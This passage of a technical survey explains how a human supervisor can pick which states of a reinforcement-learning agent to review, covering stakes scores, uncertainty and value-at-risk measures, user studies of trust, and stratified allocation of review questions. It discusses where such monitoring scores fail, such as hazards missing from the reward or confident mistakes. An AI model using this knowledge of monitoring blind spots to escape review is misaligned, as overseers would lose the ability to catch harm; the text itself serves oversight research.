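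Larger values of n identify states where the agent can withstand one mistake but not several. In the Atari shooting game Beamrider, a single random action did little harm unless the agent's gap score was high, but sixteen in a row usually did harm even when the gap score was fairly low.

These simulations are too slow to run while an agent is working, so Grushin and colleagues use them to calibrate a score that is quick to compute. They collect about 1,000 moments, each with its score and its simulated losses. From these they work out a *safety margin* for each score, which is how many random actions the agent can take before its expected loss is likely to exceed a limit set by the user. They set the margins so that the loss should stay within the limit about 95% of the time. They draw some of the moments at random and spread the others evenly across the range of scores. A sample spread only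 across scores would contain few of the very common low-scoring moments, and could miss those where the choice of action matters a lot despite the low score.

For some agents, the quick score was the largest log-probability of any action minus the smallest. For a softmax policy like the one in the table, this equals the value of the best action minus the value of the worst. The vase therefore scores 100, although the entropy of the same probabilities doesn't identify it as a state where the choice of action matters.

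For one Beamrider agent, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of its losses. A person who supervised only those moments might have prevented at most about half of the losses, because the rest happened at moments the score had ranked as safer. In Pong, one agent's quick score underestimated the stakes across a range of situations, even though the agent won nearly every point.

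### A hazard the agent never learned

The score usually comes from the same value function whose errors the review is meant to find. The delivery robot's actual reward doesn't penalize breaking the vase, so the Q-values beside it are (10, 10, 10, 10) instead of (10, 10, 10, −90), and every gap measure gives that state a score of zero. The supervisor's list of the robot's most critical states will therefore include states near lifts and doorways but none near vases.

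This can happen because the agent is badly trained or because its reward is incomplete. Training the agent better, or scoring its states with a better-trained agent, can fix the first problem. Amir and Amir note that a weak agent may not recognize states that people would consider important, and suggest combining the scores of several agents. Torrey and Taylor avoid the problem by scoring the student's states with the Q-values of a teacher that has finished learning. Simulation also helps because it measures the reward the agent actually loses rather than the loss it predicts.

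None of this helps if the reward leaves out the harm. Even a perfectly trained robot, or a group of ten, would also give no weight to breaking vases if it had the same reward.

The missing information has to come from outside the reward, and Spielberg and Azaria describe one way to get it. A person rates how critical each state in a set is, and a model learns from those ratings to score the rest. Spielberg and Azaria define criticality without reference to the best policy because people often don't know what that policy is. For example, a driving instructor can tell a student to watch out without saying whether to brake or steer. The ratings take some of the person's time and cover only hazards that the person notices in the states shown.

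A person can also check the policy's own critical states for omissions, like the missing red lights in Huang and colleagues' example. That depends on people being good at noticing omissions, which Huang and colleagues tested in their first user study.

### What people did after seeing critical states

In that study, 72 people judged policies for Pong. One group read only that the policy won 95% of its games. The other five groups saw small sets of critical states that Huang and colleagues had assembled by hand. One set was correct, one left out an important state, two included states that weren't critical, and one showed the policy taking a wrong action. The participants then said how much they trusted the policy and whether they would take control from it in each of six situations, two of which were critical.

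People trusted the policy with the wrong action significantly less than the one with the correct set, were less willing to use it, and thought it needed more help. Neither the omission nor the unnecessary states significantly affected any of these answers. People who saw either kind of flawed set tended to take control more often in the critical situations, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.11).

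The participants were good at spotting a mistake in front of them but much worse at spotting a gap in the list. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the policy could handle the missing case because Pong is so simple. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a reviewer will notice that a list of dangerous states contains no vases. The study also averaged 12 people per group, so it could have missed a modest effect.

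Almost half of the people who had seen the correct set still chose to take control in a critical situation, although they had just watched the policy act correctly in similar ones. If the same happens in real use, overseers will spend effort on states that the agent can handle.

The second study used policies that had learned to drive on a simulated highway. Huang and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 steps, took the 1,000 states (10%) with the largest gap between the best and average Q-values, and sorted them into ten clusters of similar situations. They then showed the most critical state from each cluster. Without the clustering, all ten states might have shown similar near-collisions.

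Sixty participants each judged two driving policies. They were divided into three groups, which learned about the policies from the ten critical states, a set of random states, or a one-minute recording of the policy driving. The better policy had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once in 700 steps, while the other had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once in 640. The crash rates were close, but the worse policy failed in some simple situations that the better one had learned to handle.

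People who saw the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups made that distinction. Those who saw critical states also tended to report more trust in the better policy, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. They agreed significantly more with the better policy's choice of critical states than with the worse policy's.

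Seeing the critical states also made people less inclined to take control, whichever policy they were judging. That is good if the policy deserves the trust, but one of these policies was failing in simple traffic. Participants only rated how likely they would be to intervene, and never had to take control. Since the critical states were clustered and the random ones weren't, the study can't separate the benefit of the score from the benefit of the variety.

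In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir trained three agents on a version of Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, then asked people to pick the better of two agents after watching clips of each. In the first of two experiments, with 40 participants, the odds of picking the better agent were about 12 times higher with clips of important states than with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. The opening clips could mislead participants, some of whom thought the best agent was reckless, apparently because it took more risks early on.

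In the second experiment, 48 people also saw clips from a version of the algorithm that adds variety. It compares each new state's importance with that of the most similar clip already in the summary, and replaces that clip only if the new state scores higher. Less important but different situations can therefore stay in the summary. This version beat the original on the hardest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. The original, which selects by importance alone, again beat random clips.

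Both papers tested whether people could judge an agent, which is easier than finding an unknown fault. The Pac-Man participants were also poor judges of their own accuracy. They sometimes chose more accurately with *HIGHLIGHTS* clips than with random ones but felt no more confident. Researchers still use the method as a point of comparison, as in *From Actions to Words* (2025). But its clips mainly show what an agent does at moments when the choice of action matters most. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such states don't necessarily represent the policy's goals.

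### Advice the student didn't need

Torrey and Taylor tested whether high-stakes states are also the best ones to teach. Each teacher could advise a program learning Pac-Man 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Saving the advice for important states usually worked slightly better than giving it all at the start, but in some pairings of teacher and student the difference wasn't significant. The comparison also favored importance advising, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best.

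A student that already intends to make the right move gains nothing from being told to make it, even in an important state. Torrey and Taylor therefore tried a method in which the student announces its move and the teacher gives advice only if the state is important and the move is wrong. In Pac-Man, this method beat importance advising in every teacher-student pairing they tested.

Students can't always announce their moves, so in another version the teacher predicted each move from the student's earlier play. When the predictions were right at least about 80% of the time, this version still beat importance advising, which is based on the stakes alone. In the one Pac-Man pairing where accuracy fell to 61%, it did slightly worse than importance advising.

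## Scoring how likely the agent is to be wrong

Advice doesn't help an agent that already intends to take the right action, so the delivery robot's supervisor also needs to know how likely the robot is to choose badly in each state. Calculating this directly requires knowing the right action, which is what the human is being asked for, so most methods use the agent's uncertainty instead.

### Estimating uncertainty

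One common approach is to train a committee of models and measure how much they disagree. The models learn from the same data but start from different random settings or use different resamplings of it. They should all learn the right action where the data show it clearly. Otherwise, their choices depend on random differences in training, so they pick different actions. Judah and colleagues measured this *committee disagreement* by how evenly the models' votes were split.

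Counting votes ignores how far apart each model rates the actions. Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, in *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, give an example with two models and two actions. In one state, the models' Q-values are (1, 0) and (0, 1). In another, they are (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). The vote is split in both states, but the disagreement in the second hardly matters. Chen and colleagues therefore turn each model's Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

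JS = H(average of the models' policies) − average of H(each model's policy),

where H is entropy. In the first state, the two policies are about (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73), so JS = 0.693 − 0.582 = 0.111. In the second state, it is only 0.001.

However, with two models, this divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. A disagreement over 10 points of Q-value already scores within 0.001 of that limit, so a disagreement over 100 points scores almost the same. The divergence can therefore help screen out trivial disagreements, but it barely distinguishes serious ones from disastrous ones.

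Another approach applies to *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a robot infers the reward function from an expert's actions. Several reward functions usually fit the same actions. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a person who places a vase in the center of a table. The person may want it in the center, or anywhere on the table, or above a cup. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask the expert about the states where this ambiguity leaves the robot's policy most uncertain. In simplified form, the method has four steps:

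1. Give each candidate reward function R a probability based on how well it explains the demonstrations. The usual assumption is that the expert takes action a with probability proportional to e^(cQ), where Q is the action's value under R and c reflects how reliably the expert chooses well.
2. Draw many reward functions from the resulting *posterior*, the distribution of beliefs after seeing the demonstrations.
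3. Work out the best action in every state under each of them.
4. Ask about the state where the entropy of the best action is highest.

If 70 of 100 sampled reward functions favor passing a plant on the left and 30 favor the right, the entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61. An even split would give the maximum of 0.69.

A supervisor can also treat a state as uncertain when there is little past data on it. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) assumes that the error in each estimated Q-value has a standard deviation of σ/√N, where N is how often the agent has tried that action in that state. Suppose σ is 10 and turning left has an estimated Q-value one point higher than turning right. The chance that turning right is actually better is 44% after four tries of each action and 8% after 400. This gives the supervisor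 a probability of error directly, but it depends on σ, which the user has to choose. Counting tries also works only if the same states recur, so continuous settings need a measure of similarity instead, like the one Dukkipati and colleagues used to find gaps in a log.

*Give Me an Example Like This* (Hou and Eiben, 2024) measures inconsistency in the agent's predictions. At each step, it compares Q(s, a) with the reward received plus the Q-value at the next step, then averages the size of the difference over the run. When a run scores high compared with other recent ones, the agent asks for a demonstration from the starting position with the highest recent score. Randomness in the environment can also raise the score, even when the agent has nothing left to learn. If people step out of a lift unpredictably, for example, the differences will persist even when every Q-value is correct on average.

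### Do good policies agree at critical points?

Chen and colleagues motivate their method with the claim that well-performing policies agree at critical points and diverge in less important states. If that is true, ranking states by how much policies disagree will lead a supervisor away from critical states.

The claim comes from *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), a paper on Atari games that describes training ten sets of Q-values together. All ten produced high-scoring policies, which agreed at "clearly crucial decision points" but differed at other steps. This is a qualitative observation, and the paper does not measure how agreement varies with the stakes.

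Simple arithmetic shows why this might often be true. Suppose that each model's Q-values have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. In a corridor where one action is one point better than the other, each model picks the worse action 24% of the time, so the votes split. Beside the vase, where the difference is 100 points, a model almost never picks the worse action, so the votes are almost always unanimous.

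But this assumes the errors are equally large everywhere. If the robot has hardly ever seen a collision, its estimate of how bad a collision is could be far off. With errors 100 times larger beside the vase, the models would pick the worse action there 24% of the time too. So the pattern should hold for critical states the agent has learned well, but may fail for those it has rarely experienced.

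Evidence from other settings is mixed. In Judah and colleagues' work, the ordinary active learner kept querying the expert about fallen bicycles, which fits the claim because the action no longer mattered in those states. In the *CARL* experiments, however, a language-model agent was *more* uncertain in states where its choice had a large effect on reward. *CARL* measured the uncertainty of a single policy rather than a committee, but its results show that high stakes and high uncertainty can occur together.

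Jensen–Shannon divergence solves part of the problem because it stays low in corridors where the models split over nearly equal actions. It can't raise the score of a critical state where all the models agree. That may be fine for teaching, but it is a weakness for measuring or preventing harm, because the models can agree on the wrong action.

### What an answer would change

Some uncertain states aren't worth asking about because no answer would change what the agent does. Several methods therefore score the effect of the answer instead.

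Cui and Niekum, in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, estimate how much an answer would change the robot's beliefs about the reward. The robot shows a short run, and the expert marks which parts are good and which are bad. For each action in the run, the expected information gain is

P(good) × D(beliefs after "good", beliefs now) + P(bad) × D(beliefs after "bad", beliefs now),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The probabilities matter because the most surprising answer is usually the least likely. If the robot is 99% sure that an action is good, hearing "bad" would change its beliefs a great deal, but there is only a 1% chance of hearing it.

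Cui and Niekum tested the method on 100 random grids, using a program that knew the true reward in place of a human expert. The method did much better than random queries. It took longer to match Lopes and colleagues' entropy method, in which the expert gave the right action in eight separate states per round. But the expert needed only about two division points to mark an eight-step run, and when Cui and Niekum accounted for that effort, their method did best.

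Learning about the reward isn't always useful, though. If the robot doesn't know whether it loses 5 points or 50 for hitting a plant, it will steer around the plant either way, so the answer won't change its behavior. A question's *expected value of information* is how much the robot's policy would improve after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers according to their probability. For the plant question, this is zero. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011) used a measure of this kind in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*. The measure evaluates one question at a time, so it can miss two questions that would be useful only together. Brown and colleagues also consider it too slow for a robot that has to choose questions in real time, because it needs a separate calculation for every state and action.

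Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, need only a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each action in each state. Their method asks the user whether a particular reward is at least some value b, halfway between the bounds, and either answer halves the gap. A policy's *regret* under a given reward function is how much less it earns than the best policy for that function. The method chooses the policy whose largest possible regret, over all reward functions within the bounds, is smallest. The next question is about the action with the highest score for

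gap between the bounds × how often a policy takes the action.

The policy here is either the one just chosen or the rival policy that would beat it by the most in the worst case, whichever gives the higher score. Including the rival lets the method ask about actions that the robot currently avoids but perhaps shouldn't.

Regan and Boutilier compared this with always asking about the widest gap, using 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. Their rule brought the largest possible regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, while leaving 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards. Asking about the widest gap left only 15.6% of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. Most of the uncertainty it removed did not affect the choice of policy. In a larger problem about allocating computer resources, with 900 combinations of state and action, their rule selected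 only 12% of them to ask about and brought regret almost to zero within 200 questions.

### Asking where the policy could lose most

Brown and colleagues apply a similar idea to inverse reinforcement learning, but they use probabilities as well as possible losses. Their algorithm, ActiveVaR, works like this:

1. Sample many reward functions from the posterior, given the demonstrations so far.
2. Find the most probable reward function and the best policy for it. This is the policy that the robot would use now.
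3. For every candidate state and every sampled reward function R, compute the loss Z = V*(s) − V(s). V*(s) is what the best policy for R would earn from state s onward, and V(s) is what the robot's policy would earn.
4. Sort the losses for each state and take a high percentile, such as the 95th. This is the *value at risk*.
5. Ask the expert about the state with the highest value at risk, add the answer to the demonstrations and repeat.

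The process ends when the highest value at risk falls below a limit. The user can set the limit as a percentage, for example by accepting a policy that is very likely to earn within 5% of the best possible return.

In one small example, the entropy method asks about a second state from which the robot has to cross a blue square whatever it does, so another demonstration there would gain nothing. ActiveVaR instead asks about a state next to a yellow square.

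On 8×8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the loss faster than the entropy method and random questions when the expert supplied single actions. When the expert marked parts of a run instead, Cui and Niekum's method learned more per query. But it took about 866 seconds to choose each query, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds.

ActiveVaR's advantage over random choice was small in that second comparison. Brown and colleagues attribute this to rewards and features so dense that almost any question was informative. The advantage grew when they made informative states scarce. In a related test of the worst loss from any starting state, random questions took on average 3.45 times more demonstrations to bring that loss below 0.01.

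They also simulated a robot learning where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. Before each question, the algorithm generated 50 random arrangements of the table and picked the one with the highest value at risk. Over 100 trials, this led to smaller placement errors than asking about random arrangements. The value at risk also gave an accurate upper bound on the largest error in the tests.

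### Multiplying the chance of a mistake by its cost

A supervisor who has separate estimates of probability and stakes can combine them by multiplying. Consider three places in the office:

| State | Chance of a mistake | Cost of the mistake | Entropy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway, where the robot often picks a poor angle | 40% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Beside the vase, which the robot has partly learned to avoid | 3% | 100 | 0.13 | 3.00 |
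| Top of the stairs, which the robot has almost completely mastered | 0.01% | 500 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The doorway comes first when states are ranked by uncertainty, the stairs when they are ranked by stakes alone, and the vase when they are ranked by expected loss. The vase's expected loss is ten times the doorway's and 60 times that of the stairs. If one answer would reliably correct the mistake, the expected loss also equals the value of that answer the next time the robot is in that state.

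Value at risk can select the wrong state in this example, even though it accounts for both the probability and the size of a loss. Suppose ActiveVaR has sampled 10,000 reward functions. In the doorway, the robot's policy loses 0.75 under 4,000 of them. Beside the vase, it loses 100 under 300 of them. The 95th percentile of the losses is 0.75 in the doorway but zero beside the vase, because the large losses occur in only 3% of the samples, so the algorithm would select the doorway. Ranking the states by the 99th percentile or by average loss would select the vase instead. A supervisor who uses value at risk therefore has to decide in advance how improbable a disaster must be before it stops affecting the score.

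When several mistakes are possible, each needs its own probability and loss. Suppose there is a 39% chance that the robot takes a slight detour beside the vase, with a loss of 0.1, and a 1% chance that it hits the vase, with a loss of 100. The expected loss is 0.039 + 1, or about 1.04. Multiplying the 40% chance of any mistake by the loss from the worst one would overstate the expected loss as 40.

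The product is also sensitive to small errors in small probabilities. If the chance of a mistake beside the vase were 0.3% rather than 3%, the expected loss would be the same as in the doorway. A small committee can't measure such differences. If each of ten models independently makes a mistake beside the vase 3% of the time, there is a 74% chance that none of them does. The estimated probability is then zero, and so is the product, however much the vase costs. The supervisor could set a minimum probability for every state, such as 1%. That would keep the vase on the list but raise the score of the stairs to 5 and put them first. Raising the minimum further would bring the ranking closer to one based on stakes alone.

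How often a state occurs also matters if the purpose is to teach. If the robot passes through 200 doorways a day, it loses 200 × 0.30 = 60 points there, compared with 10 × 3 = 30 beside the vase. An answer that corrected its behavior in all the doorways would therefore save more points than one that corrected it beside the vase. An overseer who can interrupt only one step today should still choose one beside the vase, because a single interruption there prevents the most harm on average.

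### Confident mistakes

The table assumes that the robot is at least slightly unsure beside the vase. If its reward has no penalty for broken glass, the uncertainty scores miss the vase just as the gap measures did. A committee's Jensen–Shannon divergence stays close to zero because all its models learn from the same reward. If none of the candidate reward functions penalizes broken glass, neither posterior entropy nor value at risk can reflect it. A measure of unfamiliarity misses the vase too, because the robot passes it every day.

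In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017) study confident wrong predictions, which they call *unknown unknowns*. In their example, a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and white or brown cats confidently labels a white dog as a cat. Such errors tend to cluster, because a gap in the training data affects many similar cases. The researchers therefore sort the cases where the model is confident into groups with similar features. They ask a person about cases from different groups, and return more often to the groups where the person finds errors. In tests on text and images, this method found more confident errors than simpler search strategies did with the same number of questions.

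The method needs features that separate the problem cases from the rest. If the robot's log records nearby objects, the supervisor can group the steps near a stand, and a few questions about that group will reveal the vase. If the log records only position and speed, those steps may end up in the same group as thousands of harmless ones.

*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) applies a related idea to agents that act in steps. It studies agents trained in a simulator that lacks some feature of the real world. For example, a robot that can't tell a glass vase from a plastic bin treats both as the same state, though it needs to keep its distance only from the vase. A person's feedback on that state looks contradictory, because the robot's action is sometimes fine and sometimes wrong. The method estimates from this noisy feedback which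 states are *blind spots*, and trains a classifier to find others among unlabelled states. In two test domains, it predicted blind spots better than the baseline methods, and the agent could use the predictions to ask for help selectively.

Both methods need human answers about states where the agent seems confident. A supervisor who uses the whole budget on the states with the highest uncertainty scores will never collect those answers.

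### Comparisons with random choice

Choosing questions by uncertainty often helps an agent learn faster than asking at random, but the benefit varies widely. Chen and colleagues measured how many training steps an agent needed to solve four control tasks with help from an imperfect expert program. Asking based on disagreement among a committee of ten beat asking at random times in all four tasks, though in Lunar Lander, the hardest, it reduced the median only from 217,500 steps to 205,000. They also measured uncertainty by adding random noise to a network's parameters. In Lunar Lander, this reduced the median from 160,000 steps with random asking to 47,500, but in Mountain Car it was slower than random asking, taking 230,000 steps compared with 170,000.

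Erskine and colleagues found that asking about the most uncertain actions improved on random asking by more when the map had many narrow passages. They tested this in Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid, and scored each agent by the area under its learning curve, so a higher score means faster learning. On an open map with many good routes, asking by uncertainty scored 34.8 and random asking scored 32.9. On the map with the most narrow passages, the scores were 26.4 and 19.1. They suggest that on open maps, the agent may be uncertain because several actions are equally good. In a simulation of insulin dosing, asking by uncertainty kept a virtual adult's blood glucose in the healthy range 88.6% of the time, compared with 80.4% for random asking. Simulated trainers gave the feedback in all these tests.

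Hou and Eiben tested their agent with 18 real people, and it learned faster than the two alternatives in the study. Participants spent less than half as much time giving demonstrations as when they chose the starting positions themselves. However, the study didn't test the same learner with randomly chosen questions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the uncertainty score.

Results for language models are also mixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes a method for choosing which pairs of responses a person should compare to train a reward model, which predicts the response people would prefer. The resulting reward models were better at picking the best of eight responses than those trained on pairs chosen at random or by other methods. Two other reward models, rather than people, judged which responses were best.

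*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports little or no such benefit in online direct preference optimization, which repeatedly trains a language model on comparisons between its own latest responses. The active method tested in the paper picks the prompts where the model is most uncertain, then the pairs of responses that differ most in the model's implied reward. This method didn't consistently produce better responses than random selection, and did worse in some tests. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own responses already give it useful comparisons, so choosing among them adds little.

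The main exception was Gemma-2B, a small model that sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained to avoid harmful responses. With random selection and one of the judges, its average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.55 points, though the drop varied greatly between runs. With active selection, the score hardly changed. Stronger models showed much smaller differences.

Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and used other models instead of people to judge the responses. Active selection also made each round of choosing and training take about 20 times as long. The extra time could be worthwhile if it saved people's time, but in most of their tests, labels chosen with active selection were no more useful than the same number chosen without it.

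## Dividing the questions between rare dangerous states and ordinary ones

Scores rank the states, but the supervisor still has to decide how many questions to ask about the top-ranked states and how many about those that look harmless. Statisticians face the same decision when they survey people. In *stratified sampling*, they divide a population into groups, called *strata*, sample each stratum at its own rate, and combine the results, weighting each stratum by its actual size in the population.

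Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor has ten days of logs containing 100,000 states. The scores flag 1,000 of these (1%) as dangerous, and the other 99,000 are *routine*. The robot picks a wrong action in 20% of the flagged states and 0.5% of the routine ones. The supervisor doesn't know these rates, but can ask a reviewer whether the robot's action was right in each of 200 states.

The log contains 695 errors, so the overall error rate is 0.695%. The robot is 40 times as likely to make an error in a flagged state as in a routine one, but routine states are so common that they account for 495 of the errors (71%).

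A random sample of 200 states contains two flagged ones on average. Each question has a 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 chance of finding an error in a flagged state, so the supervisor has a 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 67% chance of finding none, even though the log contains 200 such errors.

The best number of flagged states to ask about could be 11, 18, 100 or 170, depending on what the answers are for. Most of these figures come from the same algebra. Let n₁ be the number of questions about flagged states and n₂ the number about routine ones, with the states drawn at random within each group. The variance of a group's estimated error rate is inversely proportional to the number of questions about it. Several aims therefore amount to minimizing

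A₁/n₁ + A₂/n₂,

where A₁ and A₂ reflect how much uncertainty about each group matters. Moving one question from the routine group to the flagged group lowers the first term by about A₁/n₁² and raises the second by about A₂/n₂². At the best split these changes are equal, which gives

n₁ = 200 × √A₁ / (√A₁ + √A₂).

### Estimating the overall error rate: 11

Let W₁ = 0.01 and W₂ = 0.99 be the two groups' shares of the log. The estimate of the overall error rate is W₁ times the error rate found in the flagged sample, plus W₂ times the error rate found in the routine sample. If the robot errs with probability p, the standard deviation of a single answer is S = √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.4 in flagged states and 0.0705 in routine ones. The variance of the overall estimate is

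W₁²S₁²/n₁ + W₂²S₂²/n₂,

so √A is W × S for each group, or 0.0040 and 0.0698. The best n₁ is 200 × 0.0040/0.0738, which is about 11.

This rule is called *Neyman allocation*. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) showed that the best sample size for each stratum is proportional to the stratum's size multiplied by its standard deviation. Flagged states get more than their proportional share, which is two questions, because their answers vary more. They get only a few more because an error of ten percentage points in the flagged rate changes the overall rate by only a tenth of a point.

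Neyman also considered leaving out the less interesting stratum altogether. His example was a survey of the Polish working class, in which some districts had many workers and others had few. He pointed out that districts where only 5% of the people were workers could contain as many workers in total as the others, and that those workers' families might live quite differently. Similarly, leaving out routine states would miss most of the robot's errors.

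With 11 flagged and 189 routine states, the standard error of the overall rate is 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.59 for a simple random sample of 200. A random sample would need about 253 questions to match that. However, 0.52 is still three-quarters of the rate being estimated, and no way of dividing 200 questions would measure an error rate below 1% precisely.

### Predicting errors in ordinary use: 18

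The supervisor may instead want a model that predicts the chance of an error in any state the robot is in. The simplest such model has two parameters, the error rates in flagged and routine states. The statistical theory of *optimal design* is about how to choose observations to fit a model. Kiefer and Wolfowitz posed its central question, where to take observations and in what proportions, in *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems* (1959).

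An *I-optimal* design minimizes the average variance of the model's predictions over a chosen set of cases. Jones and Goos (2012) recommend it over more popular criteria when an experiment's purpose is prediction. In *Optimal subsampling designs*, Imberg, Axelson-Fisk and Jonasson (2023) call the criterion V-optimality and suggest averaging over the full dataset. For the robot, this means that each state counts as often as it occurs in the log.

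The usual textbook version assumes that every observation has the same variance, σ². The average prediction variance is then

W₁σ²/n₁ + W₂σ²/n₂.

Now √A is proportional to √W, which is 0.1 for flagged states and 0.995 for routine ones. The best n₁ is 200 × 0.1/1.095, or about 18.

The rare group counts for more here because its share enters the formula as W rather than W². In an overall error rate, the flagged estimate has a weight of 1%, which squaring reduces to 0.01%. But a prediction for a flagged state depends entirely on the flagged estimate, so if that estimate is ten points off, the prediction is also ten points off each time the robot enters such a state.

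But 11 and 18 aren't directly comparable, because 11 is based on the real variances and 18 on equal ones. If the answers varied equally in both groups, the best number for the overall rate would be 2. With the real variances, the best number for prediction would be about 73, because √A would be √W × S. *V-optimal designs for heteroscedastic regression* (Wiens and Li, 2013) covers this more general case, in which the noise differs from point to point. A supervisor who expects far more errors in flagged states should use a figure closer to 73 than to 18.

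### Estimating both parameters: 100

A supervisor who wants to understand the robot's behavior in both kinds of state may not care how common each kind is. A *D-optimal* design minimizes the volume of the joint confidence region for all of a model's parameters. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the design that maximizes

log det Σ π(x) x xᵀ,

where x is a list of numbers describing a possible query and π(x) is the share of the budget spent on it. In the two-group model, a flagged state is x = (1, 0) and a routine one is x = (0, 1). The matrix then has π₁ and π₂ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is π₁π₂. As the shares add up to 1, the product is largest when both are one half, which gives exactly 100 questions to each group.

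Unequal variances don't change this answer. They divide the determinant by S₁²S₂², which is the same for every split.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that a D-optimal design, which maximizes the determinant, also minimizes the largest prediction variance across all points. With equal noise, the two prediction variances are proportional to 1/π₁ and 1/π₂, so the larger one is smallest at an even split. That split gives the supervisor equally precise predictions in both kinds of state, even though one is 99 times as common.

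Several recent methods for collecting human preferences use this criterion. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses it to choose queries for people. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) computes a D-optimal set of queries to limit the worst prediction variance. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) jointly selects conversations and the teachers who will judge them. It also accounts for how an answer's predictability affects the information it provides, which earlier designs based on linear approximations ignored. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends optimal designs to ranked lists, so a learner can rank the possible answers to many questions while asking people about only some of those questions.

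D-optimality suits these problems because a preference model may have to judge options that were rare when people gave feedback. For the robot's supervisor, though, the division of questions depends on how the states are grouped. If the flagged states were split into vases, stairs and lifts, the model would have four parameters, and the best design would have 50 questions about each group. Flagged states would then get 150 questions rather than 100, even though the log was the same.

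### Estimating expected harm: 170

None of these criteria accounts for how serious an error would be. In *Factoring A-Optimality into D-Optimality and Sphericity*, Karl (2026) makes a similar point about experiments that screen many factors for a few important ones. Karl argues that the choice of criterion should begin with the experiment's purpose, including the consequences of missing an important factor or following up on an unimportant one, and that the standard criteria do not account for all of those consequences.

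Suppose that an error in a flagged state costs 100 and an error in a routine one costs 1. *Expected harm* is the probability of an error multiplied by its cost, averaged over states:

0.01 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.005 × 1 = 0.205 per state.

Flagged states account for about 98% of the expected harm, although they contain only 29% of the errors. To estimate expected harm as precisely as possible, the supervisor multiplies each group's W × S by its harm per error, c. √A is then 0.01 × 0.4 × 100 = 0.4 for flagged states and 0.0698 for ordinary ones, so the best n₁ is 200 × 0.4/0.4698, or about 170.

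The method is still Neyman allocation, applied to a different total. Estimating the overall error rate and estimating expected harm are both cases of what Imberg and colleagues call *c-optimality*, which minimizes the variance of one chosen combination of parameters. The two combinations give the flagged error rate very different weights.

*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) finds a similar shift when training programs to forecast rare events. Such training often weights each rare case by the ratio of common cases to rare ones. If the cases in both classes vary equally before this weighting, it moves the best split from proportional to equal. In the robot's log, that ratio is 99, so the cost ratio of 100 nearly cancels the difference in group size. The best split then depends mainly on the standard deviations, 0.4 and 0.0705. If those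 were equal, the best n₁ would be about 100 instead of 170.

The table shows how the four answers depend on the assumption about variance.

| Aim | What √A is proportional to | Flagged questions if variances are equal | Flagged questions with the real variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | W × S | 2 | 11 |
| Average prediction | √W × S | 18 | 73 |
| Both parameters (D-optimal) | not of this form | 100 | 100 |
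| Expected harm | c × W × S | about 100 | 170 |

The best division changes again if the goal is to prevent harm. If the reviewer could correct each error before it took effect, a question about a flagged state would prevent 0.2 × 100 = 20 units of harm on average, and a question about a routine state would prevent 0.005. All 200 questions should then go to flagged states, provided there are enough of them, because each additional question would prevent the same average harm. Dividing the questions makes sense for estimation because each additional answer about a group adds less than the one before.

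### What the wrong split costs

A supervisor with more than one aim needs to know how much precision each split loses. The next table gives standard errors for the example. These errors ignore a small correction for drawing states without replacement, which doesn't affect the best splits.

| Flagged / routine questions | Overall error rate (true value 0.695%) | Flagged error rate (20%) | Routine error rate (0.5%) | Expected harm (0.205) |
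|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 198 | 0.57 points | 28 points | 0.50 points | 0.283 |
| 11 / 189 | 0.52 | 12 | 0.51 | 0.121 |
| 18 / 182 | 0.53 | 9.4 | 0.52 | 0.094 |
| 100 / 100 | 0.70 | 4.0 | 0.71 | 0.041 |
| 170 / 30 | 1.28 | 3.1 | 1.29 | 0.033 |

With a proportional 2/198 split, the standard error of expected harm is larger than the harm itself, so the estimate is useless. Using the 170/30 split to estimate the overall error rate is nearly as bad. The supervisor has an 86% chance of finding no error in 30 routine questions, in which case the estimated overall rate is about 0.2%. With one error, the estimate is about 3.5%. The true rate lies between the two, but the supervisor is unlikely to get an estimate near it.

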